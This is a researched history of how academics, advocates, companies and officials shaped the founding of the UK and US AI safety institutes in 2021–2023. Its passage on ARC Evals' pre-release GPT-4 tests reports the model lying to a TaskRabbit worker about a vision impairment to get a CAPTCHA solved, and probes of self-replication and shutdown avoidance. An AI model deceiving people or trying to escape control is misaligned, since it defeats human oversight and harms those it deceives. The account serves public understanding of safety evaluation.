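# Outside researchers' role in founding the UK and US AI safety institutes

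## The two institutes, and who wanted such bodies before 2023

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. The British government launched its institute on 2 November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the American government announced its own the same week. The UK institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

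The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government unit that ministers announced in April 2023 under another name and gave £100 million. The US institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods.

Well before either institute existed, a small number of academics and campaigners had asked governments to build up their own ability to measure AI. Some of them went on to advise or staff the institutes. They may deserve part of the credit for the founding, but their earlier requests are only weak evidence of that. Ministers, officials, the AI companies and public shock at ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, also played a role.

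### What the institutes do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, especially whether it can cause serious harm. For instance, testers might ask a model for help with each stage of making a toxic agent, then have chemists judge whether its answers would get an amateur any further than a web search. The government named four areas for early tests: abilities that would help criminals and other attackers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of the safeguards around a model, and abilities that could let a system escape human control.

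Neither government set up its institute as a regulator. The UK government wrote that an evaluation was not a "pass/fail test", that the institute would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The work depended on access to models. Leading companies had pledged this access to the Taskforce, and the government hoped they would extend it to the institute. It also hoped companies would lend staff on temporary secondments. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, and the standards and guidance it publishes are mostly voluntary for companies.

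So both institutes had to rely on their knowledge and on workable relations with the companies whose models they tested. Because the institutes had no legal powers over those companies, the people who chose and designed the tests had a large influence on what the institutes did in practice.

### Who counts as an outsider

From here on, "outside researcher" means a researcher or advocate who was not employed by a frontier developer at the time in question. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 the main ones were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

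The definition is awkward to apply because people in this field often move between companies, universities and non-profits. Paul Christiano led a team on language models at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, then left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Because he worked at ARC, he counted as an outsider when he became an adviser to the Taskforce in 2023, but he had ties to AI companies. Besides his past work at OpenAI, he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose that company's board.

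Jade Leung, by contrast, did academic work on AI governance, then took a post at OpenAI and came to the Taskforce directly from there. Under the definition, she therefore counts as a company employee when she arrived, although she had begun thinking about AI policy at a university. In June 2021 she was both an adviser at OpenAI and a board member of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

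No definition solves this problem. Calling Christiano simply an outsider overstates his distance from the companies, but excluding everyone who had worked at one would remove many of the people who knew how to test a large model. The workable approach is to classify people by their employment at the time and mention their earlier jobs.

Most of the outsiders in this history belonged to the AI safety community, the researchers, non-profits and funders whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement gives priority to risks from advanced AI.

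### Telling influence from coincidence

Outsiders can affect a government body through ideas, advocacy, staffing and money. An official may take the design of a new unit from a published paper. Advocates may press that design on people with power, in meetings, open letters or evidence to committees. Once the unit exists, outsiders can take posts in it and shape its work. A donor can fund the think tank that wrote the paper, or research that the unit later uses.

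A claim that outsiders influenced a decision has to pass four tests. The outsiders must have acted before the decision, and what they did must have reached the people who made it. The result should resemble what they asked for, in its details as well as its subject. Finally, there must be some reason to think things would have gone differently without them. This last test, of counterfactual influence, is nearly always the hardest to pass.

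In an invented case, a cycling club publishes a leaflet in March asking the town council to count bicycles at twelve junctions and publish the figures every month. In September the council sets up a counting team, which counts at ten of those junctions and publishes monthly. According to the minutes, the councillor who proposed the team had met the club in June. The council would probably have set up a team without the club, because the national government had offered every town a grant for traffic counts in May, and neighbouring towns with no cycling club also set up teams. But the club seems to have changed where the team counts and how often it publishes.

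Outsiders may likewise have had little part in the decision to found an AI institute but a large part in designing and staffing it, or the other way round.

### The British groups and their money

Three British groups matter most for the years before 2023. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge University, studies existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Toby Ord worked, and later became an independent non-profit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) did less research of its own and existed to put academics who worked on extreme risks in touch with policymakers.

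CLTR had people who knew how government works. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and had advised the Secretary of State's office there and written speeches for it, according to his profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its director, Sophie Dannreuther, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office. This experience makes the test of reach easier to pass than it would be for an ordinary group of academics, though it doesn't show that ministers did what these people asked.

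Part of the money came from donors who shared the groups' concerns. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded CSER and helped fund it. GovAI received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was the largest funder of AI safety non-profits in 2023 and drew its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Such donors could keep a policy group going for years before any government showed interest. Their support mattered, but it was only distantly connected to any minister's decision.

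### Two proposals from 2021

In August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark made the fullest early case for state capacity in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI kept taking governments by surprise. Officials learned about the technology by calling in experts from time to time, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too haphazard and slow. They wanted permanent public infrastructure for measuring and monitoring AI instead. They used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a given task, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement over time so that officials would see changes as they happened.

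Much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed to measure was mundane, such as bias in face recognition, the growth of research fields, and the spread of AI through particular industries. But they also wanted early warning of highly capable systems. They observed that language models became more powerful when trained with more computation, and suggested that governments could learn who was about to build such a system by watching where companies were using large amounts of computation.

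They thought governments should do much of the work themselves, because in-house staff would produce results that fitted the needs of policy and the civil service would gain people who understood the technology. Outside contractors could do some of the work as long as government set the objectives. They left the form open, from extra money for existing teams to a new department, and advised starting with small pilot projects. They worried most that a government might create a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions.

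Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal partly resembles the UK institute of 2023. The UK government gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, which is very close to the paper's opening complaint. The paper's call for technical staff inside government also matches the institute. The two differ sharply on access. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what any customer could buy, and stated in a footnote that they were not asking for "privileged access" to a company's internal material. The UK institute sought special access to frontier systems from the companies that built them, and its plans included testing before deployment.

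Of the paper's two authors, Jess Whittlestone worked at CSER and was an outsider by any definition. Jack Clark had been policy director at OpenAI and had just co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a body would one day test. A sceptic could point out that the paper recommends measurement partly because it lets governments intervene with a lighter touch than regulation, and that a young AI company had reason to favour this. The worry is regulatory capture, in which the interests that a public body is meant to oversee end up steering it. But Whittlestone and Clark also warned that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". The text supports both readings, and under either one the paper is poor evidence that the idea came purely from outsiders.

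There is better evidence that the paper circulated. The authors thanked Mercer for comments on drafts, along with Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, the government's independent expert group on AI. They also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, and Matt Clifford, an investor who would later advise the Taskforce. Clifford also interviewed both authors about the paper on his podcast. So at least one person close to the events of 2023 knew the argument well, though this doesn't show whether he acted on it.

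Two months before that paper, CLTR had published a broader plan, *Future Proof*, with colleagues at CSER and Oxford (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). It argued that Covid-19 had made the public willing, for a brief period, to support preparation for other disasters, and that the government should use that period. Most of the report deals with pandemics and systems for managing risk. Whittlestone, Leung (then at OpenAI) and Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed to the chapter on AI. The two proposals of 2021 should not count as independent because they shared an author. Each also had a contributor employed by an AI company.

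In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, through either a new body or a larger monitoring team at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory unit. They also asked for £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, and £35 million a year for computing power that safety researchers and other socially useful projects could use for free. They proposed spending another £200,000 a year on "stress-testing" AI systems throughout their working lives. This proposal was chiefly for government computer systems, above all in defence, and unlike the later evaluations, it did not involve testing private companies' models before release.

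The Taskforce started in 2023 with £100 million, more than 160 times the £600,000 a year that *Future Proof* had proposed for a team to track AI progress. Outsiders had asked for something of this general kind, but on a far smaller scale and with a different target, so the 2021 proposals alone cannot explain the Taskforce.

### The sentence in the National AI Strategy

The closest thing to a visible success in these years was a short passage near the end of the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021. In it, the government said it took seriously the long-term danger from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which could change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most mental tasks, and a non-aligned one would pursue goals at odds with human goals.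 This was the AI safety community's vocabulary, and in 2021 it was unusual in a chapter on technical standards and data protection.

The UK government promised that the Office for AI, the unit in charge of the strategy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including a review of the state's own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. It also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, and to work with the security services, defence and "leading researchers" on preventing catastrophic risks.

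Some people in the effective altruism movement have credited *Future Proof* with this passage. The timing fits, since the report appeared three months earlier and Ord and colleagues had named the coming AI strategy as one of their targets. The content fits fairly well too. They had asked for progress tracking, technical experts and computing infrastructure, and the government's promises covered all three. But the promises were weaker than the requests. *Future Proof* called for money for experts and computers, while the government promised only to evaluate whether it had enough experts and how valuable the computers would be.

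The wording does not show where the passage came from. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord had warned a parliamentary committee about "an unaligned artificial general intelligence" before the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021, so the phrase was already known at Westminster. It was also common in the wider field, and an interested official could have picked it up from a book or from someone at DeepMind. The government cited no outside source for the passage. When the strategy appeared, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER issued a joint statement praising its attention to long-term challenges, but they could have written this whether or not they had helped to get the passage included.

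The University of Birmingham gave a rival account of the origins of the strategy as a whole, tracing it to a 2017 report on growing the British AI industry and a roadmap that the AI Council published in early 2021. The government also acknowledged that the AI Council had played "a key role". Britain would therefore very likely have had an AI strategy in 2021 without CLTR, CSER or GovAI, though it is much less certain that the strategy would have mentioned non-aligned AGI. Most likely, the community's arguments reached the drafters by a route that can no longer be traced from the published documents.

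Ministers did not create a testing body in 2021, and the advocates kept asking. *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, February 2022) made the case again, with AI and biosecurity still at the centre.

### Testing GPT-4 before its release

The institutes are now best known for testing powerful models for dangerous abilities before their public release, which none of the British proposals described. The early example of such testing came from California, without government involvement. ARC, the non-profit that Christiano had founded, had a team called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. OpenAI gave the team access to several versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

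The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could earn money, copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown, all without human help. OpenAI described the method in the system card, the safety document published with the model. The testers linked GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run computer code, reason in writing and pass work to copies of itself. They then tested it on separate steps it would need to survive and spread, such as deceiving a chosen person with a fraudulent message or installing a language model on a new server. In the episode that drew the most attention, the model had to get a human worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher was helping it use the website, so the episode is better evidence that the model could deceive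 than that it could act alone.

The preliminary conclusion was that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and gathering resources. But ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), so it could not check how much better GPT-4 might do with preparation. The team also did not have the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was more capable in some relevant ways. OpenAI had decided who got access to the model and on what terms.

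Judged by resemblance, this counts for more than anything British advocates wrote in 2021. When the UK government listed what it would look for under loss of control, it included the ability to deceive human operators and to "autonomously replicate", both of which ARC Evals had tried to measure. It also complained that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. By then, outside researchers had shown that a small team could do such work with a company's permission, and how much the company could hold back. A government could hope to bargain for better access, and it had secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that some tests require and no non-profit could offer.

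### NIST before the institute

The United States already had a public body that tested AI products, NIST, which owed little to the AI safety community. Whittlestone and Clark used it as a model. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked unevenly across genders and skin types. NIST followed in 2019 with a study of more than a hundred face-recognition systems from many companies. It found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups and published about 1,200 further pages of technical analysis. NIST had also influenced *Gender Shades*, which built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier.

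These outside researchers were studying discrimination by products already on the market, not catastrophes that future ones might cause. The case still shows that NIST could test many competing companies' systems at once and publish the results without the power to ban any of them.

NIST's next large project on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations. Congress had told the agency to develop it in a 2020 law, and NIST released the first version in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers who in an organisation is responsible for risk, "map" covers where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding which to act on and how. More than 240 organisations, including companies and advocacy groups, commented on NIST's drafts, so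 it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

The framework recommends that organisations measure the risks of their AI systems, but it includes no test for whether a large language model can help someone build a weapon or can copy itself to another server. In early 2023, most people with practical experience of such tests worked at the frontier developers or in a few small groups like ARC Evals.

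## Britain sets up a taskforce and turns it to safety, March to June 2023

The British government announced an AI taskforce in March 2023 to build up the country's own ability in AI, with no published plan to test models for dangerous abilities. Three months later the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was presenting the taskforce and its £100 million as an AI safety effort, and three companies had promised to let the government examine their models. Mostly different outsiders contributed to the founding and to the change of purpose. A group of government advisers, most of them academics, had asked for national capability. The warnings about extreme risk came from the AI safety community, with considerable help from the heads of the companies.

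### A taskforce for national capability

The UK government first publicly mentioned the taskforce on 13 March, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's security and foreign policy. It wrote that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had shown the potential of foundation models, and that it would set up a "government-industry task force" reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. A foundation model is an AI system, trained on a vast amount of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind.

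The new unit was to "advance UK sovereign capability" in these models, advise ministers and suggest where to invest. Ministers did not mention safety in that passage. Two days later, in the Budget, the government repeated the purpose in nearly the same words, again without mentioning safety, alongside plans to spend about £900 million on computing power for researchers.

Outsiders had asked for something like this three months earlier. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council sent ministers a memo urging them to act fast and build national capability in large language models. Its follow-up briefing in April 2023, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, cited that advice and expanded on it. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, led the group behind the briefing. He worked with Tabitha Goldstaub, the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Nick Jennings,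 and Marc Warner, who ran the British AI company Faculty. None of them worked for a frontier developer, so they count as outsiders, but the Council was not an AI safety group. The harms it listed were biased and false output, loss of privacy, monopoly and job losses.

The case that the Council influenced the decision to create the Taskforce is better documented than the case for any AI safety group. The Council wrote directly to ministers before the government acted, and the "national capability" it asked for is close to the government's "sovereign capability". The memo's effect is less clear. The government gave ChatGPT and Bard as its reasons and did not credit the Council, and by then ministers had heard of ChatGPT from the news.

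In the April briefing, the Council also listed seven functions for a national capability. The first, which was missing from the March announcements, was a "proving ground" where people could rigorously test foundation models before deployment. The others included economic growth, wider adoption, open research and national security. So mainstream computer scientists had proposed pre-deployment testing to the government before the Taskforce turned to safety. But they wrote about the "functionality and limitations" of models in general, not about specific tests like ARC Evals' check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to a new server.

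### The white paper and the pause letter

On 29 March the UK government published its plans for regulating AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It proposed a central team to track AI risks that fell between regulators. One sentence in the very long document named existential risks from artificial general intelligence among the things the team would monitor. A Cambridge researcher whose comments CSER published called the sentence encouraging and looked forward to advising the government. Press coverage later slightly understated the passage, reporting that ministers had dealt with existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability".

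The white paper also included Whittlestone and Clark's idea of monitoring large uses of computation. The government said it might create a legal duty to report models above a certain size, and asked for public comment. Many people had suggested this by 2023, so its inclusion does not prove that anyone in Whitehall had worked from the 2021 paper.

None of it involved the Taskforce. In a separate paragraph, ministers wrote that the Taskforce would help build British capability and make sure the country benefited from foundation models, and that it was too early for specific regulation of those models. In March, the government planned for one team to watch for existential risk and another to build up the industry, but had not connected the two.

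The first of the year's big public warnings came the same week. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter dated 22 March that reached most newspapers a week later. It asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Thousands of people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

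The letter came too late to affect the white paper, and British ministers never adopted a pause. The institute had also made smaller requests, including public money for technical safety research and an auditing system for AI. These requests got far less attention than the pause, but they look much more like the Taskforce's later work.

### The £100 million

In mid-April the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Hogarth warned that a few companies were racing to build what he called "God-like AI", which could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He urged governments and developers to slow down. He was an outsider, although he had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. The essay spread widely, and people in effective altruism credited him with bringing their arguments to a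 mainstream audience.

Ministers funded the Taskforce on 24 April, less than two weeks after the essay. In the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they said they would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying the technology for public services, with the first pilots to start within six months. They hoped for faster medical diagnosis and more free time for teachers. They also cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

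This was the first announcement to give the Taskforce a role in safety. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in "the safety and reliability of such systems", and that the Taskforce would prioritise this. Her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, though the remark on its own could describe the later institute's work. Ministers did not mention existential risk or examining companies' models before release. They seem to have used "safe" mostly to mean reliable enough for a customer such as a hospital to buy.

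The government's own white paper can explain the announcement's wording without the pause letter or Hogarth's essay, though someone drafting it could easily have read both. Ministers tied the wording to the white paper's approach, and trust as a condition for adoption had been a theme of that paper.

The announcement's plan for how the taskforce would be run probably helped outside researchers more than its remarks on safety. The government modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines quickly under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist. The new taskforce would likewise have an expert chair and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. This arrangement gave a newcomer unusual freedom to set the unit's direction. Ministers planned to name the chair in the summer, and until then Matt Clifford would advise them on developing the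 taskforce.

### The Downing Street meeting

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about its dangers. He had worked at Google for about ten years, so he had only just become an outsider by the definition used here. His time there probably made his warnings harder to dismiss.

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, chiefly so that AI could improve public services. The statement also gave the Taskforce the secondary task of developing approaches to AI safety that would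 inform international ones, so safety was no longer just a way to win customers' trust.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) wrongly traced the institute's origin to this meeting. The government had announced the Taskforce ten weeks before the meeting and funded it a month before, and the joint statement mentions the £100 million. The meeting more plausibly changed the Taskforce's purpose. Sunak told The New York Times that the executives had described AI's abilities as accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". He was speaking three years later about an institution he was proud of, so he may have remembered events as neater than they were. But if he was right about what moved him, part of the credit for the turn to safety belongs to the heads of the companies that the institute would test.

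TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a more detailed account, citing two people who knew about the meeting. After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

The description fits a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, but the center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The center organised the statement and gathered the signatures. In a single sentence, the signatories called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Hinton, Bengio and many other academics, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

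The two sources, talking long afterwards, probably mixed up their memories of the meeting with a statement that made headlines the following week. A signatory or an adviser might have shown Sunak the text early, since the center had to circulate it before publication to collect signatures, but TIME gave no sign that this happened. The declaration cannot have been the pause letter, because none of the three executives had signed it. The rest of the account is better supported, since the joint statement of 24 May confirms that existential threats came up.

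The extinction statement can only partly explain Britain's turn to safety, because Sunak was already discussing existential threats and had a safety role in mind for the Taskforce before the center published it. The statement may well have pushed him further. Soon after it appeared, he said publicly that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter.

### The same money for a new purpose

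The clearest change came on 12 June, when Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) put safety research first in his strategy, an international summit on AI safety second and better public services third. "With £100 million for our expert taskforce", he said, Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. Ministers had set aside that £100 million seven weeks earlier for infrastructure and public services, and Sunak announced no new money.

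Sunak also explained the emphasis on safety, telling the audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". This is the best direct evidence that the public warnings affected the government, because it comes from the person who made the decision.

He did not name the pioneers. The phrase fits Hinton and Bengio, and Hassabis nearly as well. All three had signed the extinction statement, which makes it hard to divide the credit between outside researchers and the companies. The Center for AI Safety, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, organised the statement. The chief executives' signatures gave a Prime Minister who was courting their industry a reason to take an alarming idea seriously. The pause letter had many more signatures but lacked theirs, and it seems to have moved ministers much less. But it also called for a far greater sacrifice,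 so the comparison is limited.

On 18 June Sunak's government named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit, and Hogarth spoke of a vision to "supercharge the field of AI safety". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Further down the announcement, ministers still promised growth and better public services, the older aims. They kept the Taskforce's name and budget for the time being and reordered its priorities without announcing a change of purpose.

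The dates suggest that Hogarth's arrival only partly explains the new emphasis on safety, which some press accounts credited to him. Sunak had described the Taskforce as a safety project six days before the appointment. Ministers may already have been talking to Hogarth by then, and they would have known his views, because his essay criticising the race between AI companies had come out two months earlier. His appointment seems to have been both a result of the turn to safety and a cause of what followed. He cited the extinction statement in June when he called on specialists to join the Taskforce.

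### What the companies had promised

In the same speech, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, to help build better evaluations. TIME reported that he had won this promise at the meeting on 24 May, although it was not in that day's joint statement.

A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies would share. According to TIME, officials and the companies had negotiated the wording on early access but not the technical details, which a small team in Downing Street then had to work out.

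The main question was whether the government would get the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, train it further and study what happens inside it. Without them, a tester can only send text to the company's computers and read the replies, a limit ARC Evals had already run into with GPT-4. With the weights, officials could also have tested models on secure government computers and asked about classified matters, such as nuclear weapons, without the company seeing the questions.

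The government asked the companies for the weights, and they refused. TIME reported that they did so because the weights were their most valuable property, which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft, and because they feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would then ask for them too. The government then decided that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. Officials privately admitted that they should not have made it.

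TIME placed the strained talks in the weeks after the June speech, but they lasted longer. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), which summarised a *Financial Times* report, said officials were still negotiating on 29 September to examine the inner workings of the models. The companies were reluctant and had no legal duty to agree. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Anthropic thought sharing weights created a security risk. Anthropic suggested giving the government the same kind of access as its paying customers. A government source told reporters that the companies had no simple way to grant access, because the research questions were still open.

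The two sides eventually compromised on secrecy. According to TIME, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Some researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The testers agreed not to type in anything classified and used harmless stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gave expert help with the first could do the same for the second.

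Irving was more concerned about not having the weights than were the officials who regretted asking for them. He told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour were probably possible only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had. He said his team would ask again "more intensely" if it came to need the weights. Dropping the request therefore limited the experiments the institute could run, even if it could do most of its early work without the weights.

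Even so, the promise went well beyond what British advocates had requested before 2023, and beyond the early access to a single model that OpenAI had allowed ARC Evals. A Prime Minister could ask three companies at once in his Cabinet room, and a non-profit would probably not have got the same answer.

### Clifford, Rajkumar and the officials in No 10

It is not clear from Sunak's speeches and press releases who persuaded him. Matt Clifford is the adviser whose role is most clearly documented. He had co-founded a company that backs start-ups, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government had created to fund ambitious science. The government said in its April press release that he would advise on the Taskforce's development, and TIME later credited him in a profile with helping to design it that spring. The profile also described him as on first-name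 terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, which was probably useful when Sunak made requests of them.

Clifford also knew the outside researchers' case, having read Whittlestone and Clark's paper in draft. In June 2023 he spoke at an effective altruism conference in London, where he urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. He told them that most people in policy were unfamiliar with their arguments. A government spokesperson later said that he was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", and nothing in his record contradicts that. He is best understood as a government adviser who passed ideas between outside researchers, companies and ministers. Three years later he took a job at Anthropic, and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* attacked the move as a gamekeeper turning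 poacher, though the job does not show where his loyalties lay in 2023.

Nitarshan Rajkumar fits the definition of an outside researcher better, at least until he joined the government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of him lists him as a doctoral candidate in AI at Cambridge who had earlier done research at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. He became a senior policy adviser to the Technology Secretary, and the profile credits him with co-founding the institute and co-creating the summit. When he left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in state capacity on AI. Hogarth said that he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". Although people are generous in farewell messages, both men had worked on the project,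 and their praise was more specific than it had to be.

His starting date is uncertain, and it affects what he can take credit for. UKTN reported that he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years, which would mean he was already there when ministers announced the Taskforce. Other press coverage has him starting in April 2023, after the announcement. On either date, he was inside government when the Taskforce turned to safety, but no published document records which decisions he made.

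The officials in No 10 are even harder to assess, because TIME mentioned the small Downing Street team that handled the access talks but did not name its members. Some of them may have done as much as Clifford or Rajkumar to turn the Taskforce towards safety, and may have been worried about AI before any open letter appeared.

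## The Taskforce's advisers, staff and partners, June to October 2023

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, published the names of many who worked for it, so they are easier to trace than the people who persuaded Sunak to turn it to safety. In two progress reports, dated 7 September and 30 October 2023, he listed an advisory board, several senior staff and eleven partner organisations. Four of the six named staff and all of the partners were outsiders. Members of the AI safety community were a minority in each group, but they did much of the work on how people might lose control of an AI system.

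In its first report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) adopted its new name and said its mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk from the most capable models. Hogarth argued that someone neutral had to do this, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said that the Taskforce would also strengthen British AI capability and develop uses for frontier models in public services. Hogarth wrote very little about either aim.

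### The seven advisers

Hogarth announced seven initial members of the advisory board and promised more.

| Member | Post in September 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila | Shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team |
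| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | Civil servant for 18 years, with work on online harms and crime |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Career in national security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Technology entrepreneur and venture capital investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner | Chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
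| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Sunak's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit and chair of ARIA | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups |

Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren held national security posts. Bengio and Christiano were the only AI researchers, and only Christiano led an AI safety non-profit. Bengio shared many of the AI safety community's concerns and had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. When he joined the board, he complained that far more money had gone into improving AI than into protecting the public from it, as UKTN (2023) reported. But the institute he founded was a general centre for deep learning research. Even if Bengio is counted as a member, the AI safety community had two of the seven seats, so it is misleading to describe the board as drawn from that community.

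The number of seats is a poor guide to influence, though. The director of GCHQ probably had little time for designing AI tests, and the other members would have listened to Bengio and Christiano on technical questions. But the security officials brought knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that neither researcher could have had.

There is very little evidence of what the board advised. Ministers told Parliament that its members would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work, and BusinessCloud reported that each would advise on their own field. Hogarth recorded no advice from the board in either progress report, and he did not mention the board in the second. The board was an advisory body with no obvious power to make decisions, and the technology department's top civil servant was responsible for the Taskforce's spending.

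The dates also make it hard to credit the board with the Taskforce's early choices. Hogarth announced the board on 7 September in the same report as a research director and the first six partners, one of which had been under contract since July. Clifford had joined the board in August, according to UKTN, and others may have advised Hogarth privately before their names became public. Still, the published evidence suggests that the staff did more than the board to shape the early work.

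### The staff

Hogarth named six people besides himself as working for the Taskforce or closely with it. Going by their last jobs before they joined, four were outsiders, one came from a frontier developer and one was a civil servant.

Yarin Gal, the research director, led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post as an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, worked on deep learning and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had a smaller role than Gal, helping to plan the research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described this role as consultative.

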